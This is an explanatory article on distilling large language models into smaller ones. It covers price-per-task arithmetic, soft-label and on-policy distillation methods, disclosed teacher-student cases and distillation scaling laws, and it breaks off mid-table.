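# Distilling large AI models into smaller ones: why small successors have usually been better value, and why that may stop

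## What distillation is and how value for money is measured

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually much smaller and so cheaper to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. It has since become routine among the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use it on their own models, and Google, OpenAI and Amazon also sell it as a service, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*.

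Developers sell language models in several sizes. For some years, many buyers have seen a company release a large model at a high price, then seen a smaller model do nearly the same work for a fraction of that price some months later. *Small Models Have Arrived* (French-Owen, 2026) gives a typical example. French-Owen, a software engineer, paid about $1 to build a personalised news page with the previous generation of mid-sized models, and about $0.10 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. French-Owen called the new results "pretty decent" rather than equal, and ran no scored test.

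The general claim is that a smaller model released after a large one has about the same ability at much lower cost. Whether this is true depends on what ability is divided by, and the usual choices give different answers.

### Basic terms

Language models read and write tokens, which are word fragments. Providers quote prices per million tokens, with one price for input (the text the model reads) and a higher one for output (the text it writes). Each model has a tokeniser that cuts text into tokens, and two tokenisers can produce very different numbers of tokens from the same text. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen-3.5-9B turned the same prompts into about twice as many input tokens as OpenAI's GPT models did.

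Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and "size" usually means how many there are. A dense model uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The parameters in use are called active parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Computation per token depends mostly on the active count, but the hardware still has to hold the whole model in memory, as the newsletter article *The LLM Parameter Lie* notes.

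Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers bill this reasoning at the output price, even where they hide it from the user. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this work a model does. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models describes the setting as a trade-off between thoroughness and token use within a single model. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a higher setting also makes the model read more files and check more of its own work.

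### What sets distillation apart

Hinton and his co-authors showed what a teacher adds with a small experiment on handwritten digits. They trained a large network on 60,000 images, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network trained only on the correct labels made 146. When they trained a network of the same small size to also match the probabilities the large one gave to every possible digit, it made 74. Unlike the labels, those probabilities show which wrong answers are nearly right, for example that a particular 2 looks rather like a 3. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network trained only on labels had none of the standard protections against overfitting that the large one had.

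A student can also learn from a teacher's finished answers alone. Someone without access to a closed model's internals can prompt the model, collect its replies and train a student on them.

People often mention distillation alongside quantisation and pruning, which also make a model cheaper to run. Quantisation stores a model's parameters at lower numerical precision, and pruning removes parameters that contribute little. Both compress an existing model, whereas distillation trains a different one. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) covers all three methods for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The distilled versions are four students built on smaller Llama and Qwen models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The quantised versions are R1 itself, reduced to between 1.58 and 2.51 bits per parameter. The pruned versions are several of the distilled students with some parameters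 removed. Developers can combine the methods, for example by distilling first and quantising afterwards, though according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the order affects the result.

The remaining alternative is to train a small model from scratch, on ordinary data with no teacher. Buyers cannot tell such a model from a distilled one, and developers seldom say which models they distilled from which. "Teacher" and "student" are therefore safe terms only where a developer or a paper documents the link. Elsewhere, "parent" for the larger model and "smaller successor" for the later, smaller model from the same developer are better terms, because they imply nothing about how the developer trained the small model.

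### Three measures of value

**Ability per parameter** is a model's test score relative to its size. It is a good gauge of progress in training, and it matters to anyone who has to run a model on their own machines. Artificial Analysis, which tests language models and reports their prices, charts scores against both active and total parameters on its site (*Benchmarking Methodology*). Ability per parameter does not show whether a model is good value for customers who pay by the token, though, because a developer can price a small model as high as the market allows.

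**Ability per dollar of token price** is a model's score divided by its token price. Providers charge different prices for different kinds of token, so people combine them into one. Artificial Analysis publishes a blended price with weights of seven parts cached input (text the provider has already processed), two parts fresh input and one part output. This measure doesn't account for models using different numbers of tokens for the same job.

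**Ability per dollar of completed work** compares a model's score with the cost of doing the work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair on each set, 252 comparisons in all. In 21.8% of them, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, reports that a revised version of the study found this in roughly one in three of 336 comparisons. Reasoning tokens were the main cause. When Chen and colleagues set the cost of these tokens to zero, 70% of the price reversals disappeared.

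A smaller successor can perform very well for its size and have a low list price, yet cost more than the larger model to complete a task.

### The arithmetic

The cost of one attempt at a task is a sum over the kinds of token that the provider bills:

cost per attempt = (fresh input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Output includes reasoning tokens, and some providers also charge for putting text into the cache. The cost per task is the average total charge across the tasks in a fixed test.

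The kinds of token need to be counted separately because agents, models that work through many steps with tools, reread their accumulated history at every step. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, notes that this reread material makes up most of the tokens and most of the cost. It also cites a case in which researchers removed 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent, and the bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to recover the lost information.

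In an invented example, a successor's prices are 40% of its parent's for every kind of token. Both models get the same score on a test, but the successor uses three times as many tokens of each kind.

| Per task | Parent: tokens | Price per million | Cost | Successor: tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 100,000 | $5.00 | $0.50 | 300,000 | $2.00 | $0.60 |
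| Cached input | 900,000 | $0.50 | $0.45 | 2,700,000 | $0.20 | $0.54 |
| Output | 20,000 | $25.00 | $0.50 | 60,000 | $10.00 | $0.60 |
| Total | | | $1.45 | | | $1.74 |

The successor costs 20% more. The general rule is that, at equal scores, the smaller model wins only if

price ratio × token ratio < 1

where each ratio is the successor's figure divided by the parent's. Here the product is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. At 40% of the price, the successor can afford up to 2.5 times the tokens and no more.

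The rule with a single token ratio is exact only when every kind of token grows by the same factor. If the successor tripled its output tokens and left its input alone, its bill would be $0.98, clearly cheaper than the parent's. The general rule is to calculate the product separately for each kind of token, weight it by that kind's share of the parent's bill, and add the results.

Token ratios can be well above three. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning models may generate orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary ones on the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both correctly answered a contest question about a lottery. Gemini's output price was about a fifth of GPT-5.2's, but Gemini wrote 12,335 tokens and GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023, so Gemini's answer cost about 2.5 times as much. This example illustrates the rule but doesn't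 test the claim about successors, because the models come from rival companies.

### Allowing for failures

Scores are seldom equal, and a failed attempt costs money too. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, and one that never succeeds has an infinite cost per success. When success rates differ, the smaller model is better value if price ratio × token ratio is less than its success rate divided by the parent's.

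This formula strongly favors cheap models. If the invented successor used no more tokens than its parent, and the parent succeeded 90% of the time, the successor would break even with a success rate of only 36%. Few people would call those two models equally good, and they are equal under the formula only if two conditions hold.

One condition is that a retry after a failure is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which is often untrue. A model may solve 60 of 100 problems every time and never solve the other 40, however often it retries. Erol and colleagues therefore estimate success separately for each problem, from repeated attempts, and include the price of a human expert for problems that no model solves.

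Buyers eventually stop retrying a failed task. If tries are independent, a model with a 36% success rate still leaves about a quarter of its tasks unsolved after three tries. Capping the number of tries does not raise the cost of each solved task under this assumption, because it cuts spending and the number of solved tasks in the same proportion. Solovey (2026), in *Cost Per Task, Not Cost Per Token*, writes that such a cap does raise that cost.

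The other condition is that somebody notices the failures. A test suite may catch broken code at once, but a wrong figure in a report may go unnoticed until it has done damage. Solovey adds a term for this, which is the chance that a wrong result goes unnoticed multiplied by the cost of correcting it. If the successor produces five more unnoticed errors per hundred tasks than its parent, and each costs $20 to correct, that adds an average of $1 per task, which is more than either model's price advantage in the example above. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a banking benchmark on which the savings came from adapting the instructions to each model. The result depends on having a way to tell good runs from bad ones, and it leaves out developers' time.

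Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, assign a monetary cost to mistakes. On hard questions from a mathematics benchmark, reasoning models were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent. They conclude that for meaningful work people should typically use the most powerful model available. That is a lot to conclude from one mathematics benchmark, but token costs do matter less as the cost of an unnoticed error rises.

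### The frontier, and what would break the pattern

To compare many models at once, analysts plot each one's score against its cost per task. The cost-performance frontier is the set of models and settings for which no rival is both cheaper and at least as good. Anything off the frontier is a poor buy, at least for work that resembles the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the models on its frontier in September came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.AI. For models on the frontier, the plot doesn't show whether a cheap one that often errs is preferable to an expensive one that seldom does. Zellinger and Thomson proposed their price on mistakes to settle this.

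A model with adjustable effort has one point on such a chart for each setting, and many comparisons go wrong by leaving some of them out. Suppose that at maximum effort the invented parent scores 52 and costs $3.00 per task, while the successor scores 50 and costs $1.74. An announcement could fairly describe the successor as nearly as good at 58% of the cost. But if the parent also scores 50 at medium effort, for the $1.45 in the table, a buyer who needs a score of 50 has no reason to choose the successor.

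The pattern breaks when the parent, at some effort setting, is at least as good as the smaller successor for no more money. It breaks only in part if the parent beats the successor's expensive settings but has no setting that matches its cheap, weaker option. A successor that is much cheaper but much worse does not fit the pattern, even if it is on the frontier, because the claim is about models of nearly equal ability.

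A fair comparison needs prices from the same date and scores from the same version of the test. Artificial Analysis changed the contents of its main index in June and again in September 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes a further version, 5.0.1, with nine evaluations. Both scores and costs depend on which tasks the index includes. The company also updates its cost figures with live measurements of how much input each provider serves from cache, so a model's cost per task can change even if the model stays the same.

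Small differences in cost are weak evidence that one model is better value than another. Moon put 30 contest problems to Claude Sonnet 5 in two ways, once explicitly asking for high effort and once leaving the setting out, which according to the documentation also means high effort. The explicit requests cost about 15% more per call, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Since the cost of nominally identical requests can differ by that much, a successor that is 10% cheaper than its parent on a short test may not be cheaper in general.

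## How a small model is trained from a large one

In the best-documented cases, a developer pretrains the small model (the student) on ordinary text, as it would any other model, and only then uses the larger one (the teacher). Methods for this later stage differ in whether the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token or only finished text, and in whether the teacher or the student generates the text the student trains on.

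### Soft labels

The method that Hinton and colleagues described in 2015 uses the teacher's probabilities. A network first computes a raw score for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of answer i, and T is the temperature, which is 1 in normal use. Raising T evens out the probabilities. This helps because a good teacher often gives one answer nearly all the probability, and what it has learned about the alternatives is in the very small probabilities that remain. It might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. At a temperature of 1, differences that small barely affect training.

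The student's loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two parts. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) also gives it in this form:

loss = (1 − λ) × CE + λ × T² × KL(q ‖ p)

CE is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct answer at T = 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's softened probabilities p lie from the teacher's softened probabilities q:

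KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_i q_i × ln(q_i / p_i)

The KL divergence is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts of the loss, and T² keeps them in proportion when the temperature T changes, because the soft part's influence on training otherwise shrinks as T rises. Hinton and his co-authors used cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities instead of KL. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the two differ only by a constant, so the student learns the same thing. Hinton and his co-authors generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the correct labels than on the teacher's probabilities.

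In an invented example, a student with a vocabulary of three tokens must predict the last word of "She drank her tea from a cup".

| | cup | mug | ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.890 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| Student A, T = 1 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 |
| Student B, T = 1 | 0.762 | 0.048 | 0.190 |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.077 |
| Student A, T = 2 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Student B, T = 2 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 |

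Both students give "cup" the same probability, so each has a cross-entropy of 0.27 with the ordinary label. But student B ranks "ladder" above "mug", and at T = 2 its divergence from the teacher is 0.14, compared with 0.04 for student A. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.42 for B and 0.21 for A.

The soft label can also raise a word's score when ordinary training would lower it. The sentence ends in "cup", so ordinary training slightly lowers B's score for "mug". The teacher's softened probability for "mug" is higher than B's, so the soft part of the loss raises that score. In this example the soft part has the larger effect, and the score rises overall.

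Another of the 2015 digit experiments shows most clearly how much a student can learn this way. Hinton and his co-authors removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. The student at first misread 133 of the 1,010 test images of a 3, mostly because it had learned that 3 was almost never the answer. After the researchers corrected that one tendency, by an amount they chose to suit the test set, the student recognised 98.6% of the test 3s. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when it looked at other digits.

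The best temperature depended on the student's size. Students with 300 or more units in each layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. A student with 30 per layer, too small to capture everything the teacher had learned, did best between 2.5 and 4, where the least likely answers count for little.

A conference rejected the paper, according to Quanta Magazine, but developers adopted the method within a few years. One early result was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the language model Google introduced in 2018.

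A language model makes the same calculation at every token, but over a far larger vocabulary. DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Matching probabilities this way requires the teacher's full output, and the usual form of the method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

### Training on text the teacher wrote

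The teacher's finished answers are easier to transfer than its probabilities. The developer fine-tunes the student on these answers with a plain cross-entropy loss, treating each token as the correct one. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) explains that, over enough samples, this trains the student toward the same target as matching the probabilities, because the teacher's likelier tokens appear more often. Each sample carries less information than the probabilities would, though, so the student needs many samples.

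DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, is the best-known documented case. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes six students that DeepSeek built by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's open Qwen models and two of Meta's open Llama models. The training set held 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Around 600,000 samples were reasoning traces, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the rest covered general tasks such as writing and translation. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several answers and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read, so the students were trained on better work than the teacher produces on average.

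The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
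| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. The 32B student came within eight points of that with about a twentieth of the parameters. It needs far less memory than R1 but only slightly less computation per token, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The 70B student needs more computation per token than R1. The 14B student scored 69.7% and needs less memory and less computation than R1.

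DeepSeek emphasized that the 1.5B student beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, on mathematics. But GPT-4o did not write out long reasoning before answering, and it did much better than the student on science questions and programming. The comparison with reinforcement learning is more useful because the models are the same size. DeepSeek trained a 32B Qwen model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 7 to 26 points lower than the distilled 32B model.

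DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a small mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later attempt with a 7B mathematics model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version of that model. Small models can therefore learn to reason without a teacher, but in DeepSeek's tests they scored much higher when they learned from a large model's traces. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its six students after distillation, but expected that doing so would have raised their scores substantially.

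### Why a student's errors build up

A student trained on the teacher's text learns to continue passages the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text unlike any it trained on, which makes another mistake more likely.

Song and Zheng trace the theory to earlier work on imitation learning, the study of machines that copy an expert's actions. If a learner errs at a rate ε in situations the expert would encounter, its worst-case total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT², rather than εT as one might expect. Suppose a student slips on one token in 10,000, and every token after a slip is also bad. A 1,000-token answer then contains about 48 bad tokens on average, compared with 0.1 if slips had no after-effects. A 2,000-token answer contains about 187, nearly four times as many.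 Real models often recover from a slip, so these figures are upper bounds. But reasoning traces run to thousands of tokens, which makes any tendency for errors to compound damaging.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text. In each round, the student answers a prompt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token in the answer. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.40 and the teacher would have given it 0.02, the score is ln(0.02 / 0.40), or about −3. Training makes tokens with negative scores less likely and those with positive scores more likely, and the next round starts from the adjusted student.

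The student, which is smaller and cheaper to run, generates the text. The teacher only has to process it, which takes a single pass.

### What forward and reverse KL reward

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so it matters which model comes first. The formula above, KL(teacher ‖ student), is forward KL. It is large when the student gives little probability to outputs the teacher often produces. Reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), is large when the student often produces outputs the teacher seldom would. Both are zero if the student matches its teacher exactly. A small student usually can't, so the two losses lead to different compromises.

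Suppose a teacher has two good ways to begin a proof and uses each 49.5% of the time, and uses a third, bad way 1% of the time. A student that can't match this exactly might spread its probability equally over all three, or put 98% on one of the good ways and 1% on each of the others.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student that spreads evenly | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Student that concentrates | 1.59 | 0.63 |

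The first student has the lower forward KL because it covers everything the teacher does, even though it begins a third of its proofs badly. The second has the lower reverse KL because it nearly always uses one good method.

The score in the on-policy procedure above is a sampled version of reverse KL, which many recent methods use, but reverse KL is not always better. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) treats the direction of the KL and the source of the text as separate choices and tests the combinations. Reverse KL consistently gave higher accuracy straight after distillation but less varied answers, which hurt later reinforcement learning. In one comparison, a student trained with reverse KL began reinforcement learning at about 45% on a mathematics test and fell to about 36%, while one trained with forward KL began at about 40% and rose to about 45%. Reinforcement learning improves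 a model by finding which of its varied attempts succeed, and the reverse-KL student's attempts varied little.

### A score for every token

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the student writes a whole answer and receives one reward, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Such a reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer, and doesn't show where a mistake occurred. On-policy distillation instead gives the student a score at every token.

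Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, illustrates this with a trick question about how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The right answer is none, because they melt. A small Qwen model wrongly treated the question as an arithmetic problem. The teacher, a large Qwen model, gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from everything before it.

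A score based only on the token the student sampled can mark that token as bad without indicating a better one, and a good alternative to which the student gives almost no probability gets hardly any help, as Song and Zheng point out. Sampling also makes the scores noisy. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this noise often made training unstable, so DeepSeek instead compared the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position.

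The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the best-known figure for how much computation distillation saves. Alibaba's Qwen team put its largest models through four stages of training after pretraining, then distilled them into smaller ones, using a tenth of the GPU hours that the four stages would have taken. The report also compares the final step, on-policy distillation, with reinforcement learning, in results that Thinking Machines Lab reproduces. A model trained first on teacher-written text scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised that to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. On GPQA Diamond the two methods were much closer, at 61.3% and 63.3% respectively. The saving applies to each small model, but the large teachers had to go through all four stages first.

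Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own version with an 8B Qwen model. After fine-tuning on 400,000 examples of text written by a larger model, the student scored 60% on AIME 2024. The company estimated how much computation, in floating-point operations, it would take to raise that to 70% by each of two routes.

| Route to 70% | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
|---|---|---|
| More teacher-written text (2 million prompts, extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
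| On-policy distillation (about 77,000 prompts) | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

If somebody else has already generated the teacher's text, on-policy distillation takes about a ninth as much computation as training the student on that text. If the developer has to generate the text too, on-policy distillation takes about a thirtieth as much.

These ratios are rough estimates. The company did not run the first route to the end, but extrapolated from a trend in which the student's score rises with the logarithm of the number of examples. Its estimate that reinforcement learning would cost about the same rests on assumptions about Qwen's training set-up. The table uses the cost of a 32B teacher, but according to a note, the actual teacher was Qwen3-8B, a finished model the same size as the student, because it gave slightly better results. This makes the cost estimate conservative, but it also means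 that one of the most widely cited demonstrations of on-policy distillation did not distill a larger model into a smaller one at that step.

In a separate test, Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train an 8B model, then distilled the result back into the untrained original. Distillation took fewer than 10 steps to reach a level that reinforcement learning had reached in 70, and the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less computation. These figures cover only copying an existing skill, which reinforcement learning still has to find first. The company explains the gap by saying that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to searching.

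There are also objections to the method itself. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" as a reward, meaning that a student can only score well by doing what the teacher would probably do, but Song and Zheng's survey reports that an earlier method, MiniLLM, needed safeguards because the student could otherwise lower its reverse KL by writing short, repetitive or meaningless text. The problem may be milder in the simpler version, which, unlike MiniLLM, does not reward each token for its effect on later ones. Other work in the survey found that a teacher gets worse at continuing a mathematical argument as the student's text before it gets longer. A teacher that is excellent on its own work can assess a weak student's work unreliably, and much stronger teachers do not always produce better students.

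### Training together, and pruning first

All of these methods use a finished teacher, but a developer can also train both models at once. Meta did this with its Llama 4 models, using Behemoth, which has about 288 billion active parameters, as the teacher for Maverick, which has 17 billion. Behemoth was still in training when Meta announced the models in April 2025. A model in pretraining already computes a probability for every token it reads, so the developer can save those probabilities and use them as soft labels for the smaller model on the same text. Meta called this codistillation, and its loss function shifted the balance between the soft labels and the ordinary ones during training. The disadvantage is that the student learns at first from a partly trained teacher.

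In 2024, NVIDIA researchers described a way to make the student from the large model itself. They prune the large model, then retrain what remains with the original model as teacher. From a 15B model they made versions with 8 and 4 billion parameters, and each needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model of that size trained from scratch. A small model made this way is clearly a reduced form of the large one, since its parameters began as the large one's.

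### Teachers the same size as the student

Much of the distillation that developers reported in 2026 was meant to combine specialist models, not to make a model smaller. Hugging Face, a site where many developers publish open models, reviewed the year's technical reports in *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) and found that most leading laboratories had adopted the same method. Using reinforcement learning to teach a model one skill after another tends to damage the skills it learned earlier. Laboratories therefore make several copies of one base model and use reinforcement learning to turn each into a specialist in a field such as mathematics or programming. They then merge the specialists into a single student by on-policy distillation. The specialists are usually the same size as the student.

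DeepSeek-V4 is the most fully described example. DeepSeek replaced a whole stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialists. The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL terms, one for each teacher:

loss = Σ_i w_i × KL(student ‖ teacher_i)

The weights reflect how important each specialist is, and are meant to make the student learn from whichever one fits the task, such as the mathematics specialist for mathematics. Storing ten or more sets of probabilities over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 would take too much space, so DeepSeek kept only each teacher's last internal state at each token and recomputed the probabilities from it when needed.

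Hugging Face describes several other developers' versions. The name "multi-teacher on-policy distillation" comes from the report on MiMo-V2-Flash. NVIDIA used more than ten specialist models as teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, its largest model. GLM-5 went through a final distillation pass, with an earlier version of itself as the teacher, to recover abilities that later training had weakened. The software company Cursor used its model Composer 2.5 as its own teacher, training it to respond without a hint in the prompt as it would with one.

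Thinking Machines Lab measured how well distillation from an earlier version of a model restores abilities lost in further training. The lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of the lab's internal documents and ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. After distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, the model scored 83% on following instructions and 41% on the document questions.

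Using teachers the same size as the student is an old idea. In the 2015 paper, Hinton and his co-authors averaged the predictions of ten speech-recognition networks and distilled the average into one network of the same design as each of the ten. The ten together classified 61.1% of the sound frames correctly, the single student 60.8%, and a network trained without teachers 58.9%. The student needed about a tenth of the computation of the ten together, though it was no smaller than any one of them.

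Distillation can also work differently when the student is smaller than its teacher. Song and Zheng describe a 2026 method with which students beat their teachers' reported scores when the two were the same size or when there were several teachers, but a smaller student scored below its teacher. This is one method in a few settings, but it is a reason not to assume that results from merging specialist models also apply to shrinking a large one.

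Flash, the small model in the DeepSeek-V4 family, is easily mistaken for a compressed version of the large one, Pro, because DeepSeek used distillation. But DeepSeek pretrained the two separately, Flash (13 billion active parameters) on 32 trillion tokens and Pro (49 billion) on 33 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* does not name Pro as a teacher of Flash in its account of the distillation stage.

Flash also did not need such a teacher to overtake an older, larger model. Before any distillation, its pretrained version scored 68.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has nearly three times as many active parameters, scored 65.5%, though it remained ahead on some programming and mathematics tests. DeepSeek attributes the gains to a better design, better data and improvements in training.

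### What technical reports disclose about teachers

The Qwen3 report is unusually informative because it covers both the teacher and student models. According to the summary in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model were all distilled from the two flagships, which have 32 and 235 billion parameters.

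| Model | Teacher, as disclosed | Larger than the student? | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six distilled R1 models | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes in total parameters | Teacher's text |
| Smaller Qwen3 models | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B | Yes | Teacher's text, then on-policy |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | A "large" instruction-tuned model, unnamed | Yes | Not specified in detail |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Usually the same size | On-policy |
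| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists by field | Usually the same size | On-policy |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten specialists | Usually the same size | On-policy |
| GLM-5 | An earlier version of itself | No | On-policy |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | Itself, with a hint | No | Self-distillation |

For the three models with specialist teachers, the sizes rest on Hugging Face's general description of the group.

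A student's training data may not all come from the finished model named as its teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the students' training data as generated with R1, but its data appendix traces the reasoning samples to an intermediate version, saved during the first round of reinforcement learning, and some of the other samples to the data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used the same dataset to train R1 itself.

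The Qwen3 report also lets readers separate the gains from distillation from those that came before it. The small Qwen3 models were already strong after pretraining, before they learned from the flagships. The pretrained 14B model beat its predecessor of the same size on all 15 of the team's benchmarks and came close to the previous generation's 32B model. A buyer comparing only the finished 14B model with an older 32B one would see the combined effect of better pretraining and a better teacher.

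Google disclosed less about Gemma 3, its family of open models. In the technical report, as quoted by Hugging Face, Google credited a "large IT teacher" (IT means instruction-tuned) but did not identify the model. Hugging Face could only infer that the later Gemma 4 was also distilled, because the description of its training resembled Gemma 3's.

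## Controlled experiments on what a student can learn

Commercial models differ from their predecessors in several ways at once, so their technical reports seldom show how much a teacher contributed. Researchers can measure that contribution by training many small models that differ only in their teacher, size or amount of training text.

The most extensive work of this kind, Apple's *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students were trained only on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, not on the token that actually followed, and they used different text from their teachers. This is distillation during pretraining, whereas the developers described above mostly distil afterwards.

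The researchers scored every model by its loss, which is its cross-entropy on text it had not seen, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.5 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 8%.

### A formula for the student's loss

For ordinary training without a teacher, the loss follows a well-known pattern:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is not perfectly predictable. A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. Researchers fit the remaining constants to their results. Training on more text reduces only the loss from limited data, so a small model eventually stops improving.

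To extend the formula to distillation, Busbridge and his co-authors first varied the students while holding each of six teachers fixed, then varied the teachers while holding each of four students fixed. In the second set they gave each group of teachers the same computing budget, spent either on more parameters or on more tokens. Teachers with the same loss produced equally good students, however they had reached that loss. The teacher's loss, L_T, could therefore stand for everything about the teacher:

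L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L_alone))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′ / N_S^α′ + B′ / D_S^β′)^γ′

L_S is the student's loss, N_S its number of parameters and D_S the number of distillation tokens. L_alone is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are positive constants.

The first term is the teacher's own loss, which a student of unlimited ability would match. The rest is the extra loss from imperfect imitation. Its last factor reflects the student's limits and shrinks as the student grows or trains on more data. The two factors before it depend on how good the teacher is. If the teacher is much worse than the student would be if trained without it, the square bracket is large, so raising it to a negative power gives a value close to zero, and the student copies the teacher almost exactly. As the teacher improves,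 the bracket falls towards 1 and L_T^(−c₀) rises, so the extra loss grows. The constant d₁ sets where the shift between these two regimes occurs.

The table shows the formula's results for invented constants: L_alone = 2.60, c₀ = 1, c₁ = 50, d₁ = 1, f₁ = 0.1, and a last factor of 1.5.

| Teacher's loss | Extra loss from imperfect imitation | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 2.60 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
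| 2.40 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
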